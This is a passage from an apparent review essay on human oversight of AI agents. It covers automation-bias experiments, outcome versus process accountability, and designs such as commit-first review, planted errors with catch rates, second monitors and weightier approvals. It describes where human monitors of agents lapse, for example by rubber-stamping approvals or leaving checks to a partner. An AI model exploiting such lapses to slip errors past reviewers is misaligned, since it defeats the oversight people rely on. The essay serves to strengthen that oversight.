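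Skitka's second NASA experiment had a similar result. In it, 144 students, working alone or in pairs, had six opportunities to make omission errors and six to make commission errors. Students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions made 3.8 commission errors on average, those who were told they must verify them made 3.3, and those who were told about both kinds of error and how to avoid them made 2.6. Only this last group did significantly better. Showing half the students the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction from the aid made no difference.

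Knowing how a machine fails, unlike being told to verify, gives people a reason to look and some idea of where to look. Still, the students who heard about the errors followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. They also missed as many unannounced events as the others, perhaps because no instruction appeared on the screen to make them suspicious.

### Answering for results or for method

Overseers can be held accountable for what happened (outcome accountability) or for how they reached their decision (process accountability). Earlier laboratory studies mostly favoured process accountability. People who must answer only for results can become anxious, stick with failing choices and think less carefully. They also get no guidance on how to do better, which one pair of researchers compared to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

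In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested both kinds over a much longer period. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for accuracy, for process, or equally for both. Everyone had the same forecasting training. Half of the process score came from measures such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful those explanations were.

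Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. For a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who gives the true one a probability of *p* scores

(1 − *p*)² + (0 − (1 − *p*))² = 2(1 − *p*)².

A perfect forecast scores 0, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The table shows the score for each group's averaged forecasts and the value of *p* that would produce that score.

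| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability given to the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 0.277 | 63% |
| Both | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |

People held accountable for outcomes made the most accurate forecasts, and their advantage over people held accountable for process grew with time. But those held accountable for process wrote explanations that better helped others improve their forecasts. This could matter in an organisation where developers need to learn from each other's discoveries about how an agent fails.

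In a separate comparison, people with no accountability scored 0.411 and people accountable for outcomes scored 0.282. The difference is large, but Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were not well matched. The people with no accountability also got no feedback on their forecasts, so the accountable group may have done better because they knew their scores rather than because they were held to account.

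Overseers of AI agents lack the frequent accuracy scores that helped make outcome accountability work for the forecasters, who got one about three times a month. If an agent gets 0.2% of its edits wrong, a developer who approves fifty without reading them has about a 90% chance of letting no error through. If developers were judged by outcomes, most careless ones would look like careful ones, and the unlucky few would take the blame.

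Process accountability avoids this reliance on luck, but people can satisfy a measure without doing the work it is meant to show. Drivers nudge the steering wheel to satisfy a sensor, and a developer who must spend 30 seconds on each approval can wait 30 seconds without reviewing the code. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their coding experiment that neither activity, confidence nor a correct final result is enough to show whether someone is really overseeing an agent. They recommend helping people recognise when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. Under a process standard based on this, the developer would have to identify evidence they looked at that would have been different if the code had been wrong. Rerunning the agent's own tests would not be enough for the billing edit, because those tests pass whether or not the code is right.

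### Which designs have a test behind them

Experiments that hold some overseers of AI agents accountable but not others are hard to find and may not exist. Dhanorkar and colleagues complain that most work on human oversight of AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did use a real computer-using agent, but they compared ways of displaying its steps and did not vary what reviewers had to answer for. The evidence for specific designs therefore comes mostly from other kinds of work.

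| Design | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep the AI's findings on record | Tested on five radiologists |
| Add a second person to monitor the system | Tested on a simulated control-room task |
| Record one's own judgement before seeing the AI's | Tested in radiology and hiring; only proposed for AI agents |
| Plant errors and report the catch rate | Tests with AI agents measured the catch rate, but had no comparison group without feedback |
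| Name one owner for each agent | Only proposed |
| Ask for fewer but weightier approvals | Partly tested with AI agents |

### Keeping the AI's opinion on file

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether a permanent record makes radiologists more careful. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. In three of the sessions, the radiologists also saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" that they believed came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen these verdicts themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They told the radiologists whether the hospital's file would keep the AI's result. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area on "abnormal" images.

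| Session | Cancers missed when the verdict was wrongly "normal" | Healthy patients sent for a scan when the verdict was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Keeping the result on file made the radiologists follow wrong verdicts more often. The difference was statistically significant for the healthy patients but not for the cancers. It was also small, since 5.5 percentage points is about two of the 40 decisions that five radiologists make when reading eight X-rays. For the four missed cancers, the difference is about one decision out of 20. The box may have helped, but it always came last, after the radiologists had seen the images three times.

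Bernstein and colleagues think that agreeing with the AI feels legally safe when its opinion is on record. Radiologists have a reason to feel this way, since mock jurors in their study were harder on a radiologist who missed something the AI had found. In the X-ray experiment, though, nobody could sue, and the radiologists believed in every session that senior colleagues would compare their performance. The sessions differed in whether a disagreement with the AI would leave a record.

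A record can make overseers accountable for disagreeing with the machine instead of for being wrong. An approval log could do the same to developers. If a manager asks about every refusal that delayed work but never about an approval, developers will learn to approve. Asking them to explain a random sample of both approvals and refusals would remove that bias, though this suggestion is untested.

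### A second monitor or a single owner

Adding a second person is a traditional safeguard in power stations and cockpits, but people who know about each other do not fail independently. Duplication works very well for machine parts that fail independently, because two parts that each fail one time in ten will both fail only one time in a hundred.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. Among other tasks, they could check 144 automatic diagnoses against the raw data. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count. Those working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while those with a partner fully checked 85. The gap widened over the session, as people with a partner checked less and those alone checked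 slightly more.

The two members of a pair together covered 125 diagnoses, not significantly more than the 112 covered by one person. However, there can't have been many more than nine pairs, so a real benefit of that size could easily have gone undetected. Even if the benefit was real, it took a lot of checking, since the pairs made about 169 checks to cover 13 more diagnoses than a person working alone.

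People with a partner were much less likely to say they were solely responsible for the monitoring, and in fact they were not. They did not report feeling less liable or less motivated. They may have reasoned that one check was enough and that the partner would make it. The automation never failed in this experiment, so the experiment measured checks, not missed errors.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also counted missed errors. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment checked about as much as people working alone, and adding a second person then helped.

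This is one of the clearest results in favour of accountability. With the system, task and number of people unchanged, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore both checking and detection. But the lapse came from sharing the work with another person, and nobody has shown that individual feedback has the same effect when someone shares the work with a machine.

The experiment is also relevant to the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a face match. If an organisation records only that both agreed, each may leave the work to the other. Recording each person's misses separately should make this less likely.

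Cummings proposes involving as few people as possible in a decision, so that responsibility doesn't spread among them. Naming one owner for each agent follows the same logic. This would make it harder for a team to ask why Kevin made a mistake, but listing an owner in a register doesn't ensure that anyone will ask that person to explain an approval. The pairs that expected individual feedback did well without a single owner, which suggests that the visibility of each person's work is what counts. Having one owner also leaves nobody else checking the agent when that person is tired, on holiday or busy watching forty others.

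### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In commit-first review, people record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. Bernstein and colleagues' first session suggests what this might achieve. Without AI, the radiologists missed only 2.7% of the cancers that the AI would later call normal. If they had recorded those first readings, nearly all of the AI's misses would have produced a visible disagreement. They might still have followed the AI, but they would have had to change a recorded opinion to do so.

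Kupfer and colleagues cite a 2021 hiring experiment in which people who looked at candidates before seeing an automatic ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, and more confident in their abilities, than people who saw the ranking first. However, people can feel satisfied and confident even when they choose badly.

An agent's work is harder to judge in advance, because a developer who wrote the code first wouldn't need the agent. But the developer can first write down one or two things that must be true of the result. Before opening the billing edit, they could have noted that a customer whose only charge was cancelled should owe nothing. A one-line test would then have exposed the error. This takes a few minutes, which is reasonable for a function that bills customers but too long for each of fifty routine commands.

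### Planting errors and reporting the catch rate

Planted errors could give overseers regular results like those forecasters had. Anthropic's study of its coding testers shows that a company can plant errors safely, but it did not test whether people improve when they learn their scores. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved after feedback, but all of them received it, so there was no comparison group.

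Small samples limit what a company can do with the results. Suppose a developer handles fifty approvals a day, one of which is a planted test. If the developer catches 15 of the 20 plants over twenty working days, their true catch rate could be between about 51% and 91%. That range is too wide to justify disciplining anyone. For a team of ten with the same average catch rate, the range is about 68% to 81%, which is narrow enough to show whether the team's checking is deteriorating.

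In Yin and colleagues' scheme, workers earn a bonus for each planted error they find, so checking stays worthwhile for them however rare the real errors are. But the company may end up paying for checks that cost more than they save, because planting errors doesn't make the real ones more common or more costly.

The company would also have to count false alarms. A developer who refuses everything catches every plant.

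### Fewer but weightier approvals

If people have limited attention, it seems better to spend it on five important decisions than on fifty trivial ones. Claude Code users do question plans far more often than single commands. But in Yan's trial, a filter that cut prompts from eighteen to ten did not help people block more of the unwanted actions.

A filter that chooses which actions the developer reviews can also make mistakes. Suppose it sends nine out of ten dangerous actions to the developer and lets the tenth run without review. If the developer catches 80% of those they see, this setup stops 72% of the dangerous actions. That is an improvement only if the developer would have caught fewer than 72% when reviewing every action. Bernstein described the same trade-off in an interview with AJMC (2026) about AI that clears normal scans without a radiologist. A more cautious threshold wrongly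 clears fewer patients but leaves more scans for people to read.

Mitchell and colleagues would object to moving approvals to the beginning or end of a task. They argue that reviewing outputs doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do. People therefore need to supervise the agent while it works. On this view, a weightier approval would have to come just before an action that is hard to undo, such as putting the new billing code live. An automatic check could handle the routine commands in between, as auto mode does. None of the trials with AI agents compares approvals placed this way with a steady stream of prompts.

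### What accountability can cost

Fear of blame can lead overseers to protect themselves without making better decisions. Whether they defer to the AI or reject its work depends on which mistakes get people into trouble. The radiologists tended to side with the AI when its opinion was on file. A developer whose company punishes bad approvals but not needless refusals may instead send back good work to be safe.

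More checking also slows the work, and when errors are rare and quick to fix, it can take more time than it saves. A manager who sees only the developer's approval record could easily miss the lost time.

There is less evidence on stress. Earlier studies that Chang and colleagues review suggest that answering for results can make people anxious enough to perform worse, especially when they have little control over those results. Wilkins found no significant difference between accountable players and the rest on six measures of workload, including frustration. But that study had 40 people play a game for one session, so it can't show how months of scrutiny would affect a developer.

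Another open question is how long the benefit lasts, as Wilkins points out. Most of the experiments ended within a single session. The forecasting tournament is more encouraging because the advantage of outcome accountability grew over ten months, but those forecasters kept getting scores. An instruction given on the first day of a job and never followed up may wear off as quickly as drivers learned the timing of their cars' alerts.

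Accountability does the most harm when people can't do what they must answer for. Cummings describes how US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the war in Iraq, killing three people. The operators lacked training, had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, and relied on displays that were confusing and often wrong. Making them answer for every launch might have made them more anxious, but it wouldn't have given them more time or better displays. Faas and colleagues' drone supervisors also lacked a real choice, because only one action was available to them. Supervisors in either position need a real choice, and the time and information to make it, before anyone asks them to justify what they chose.
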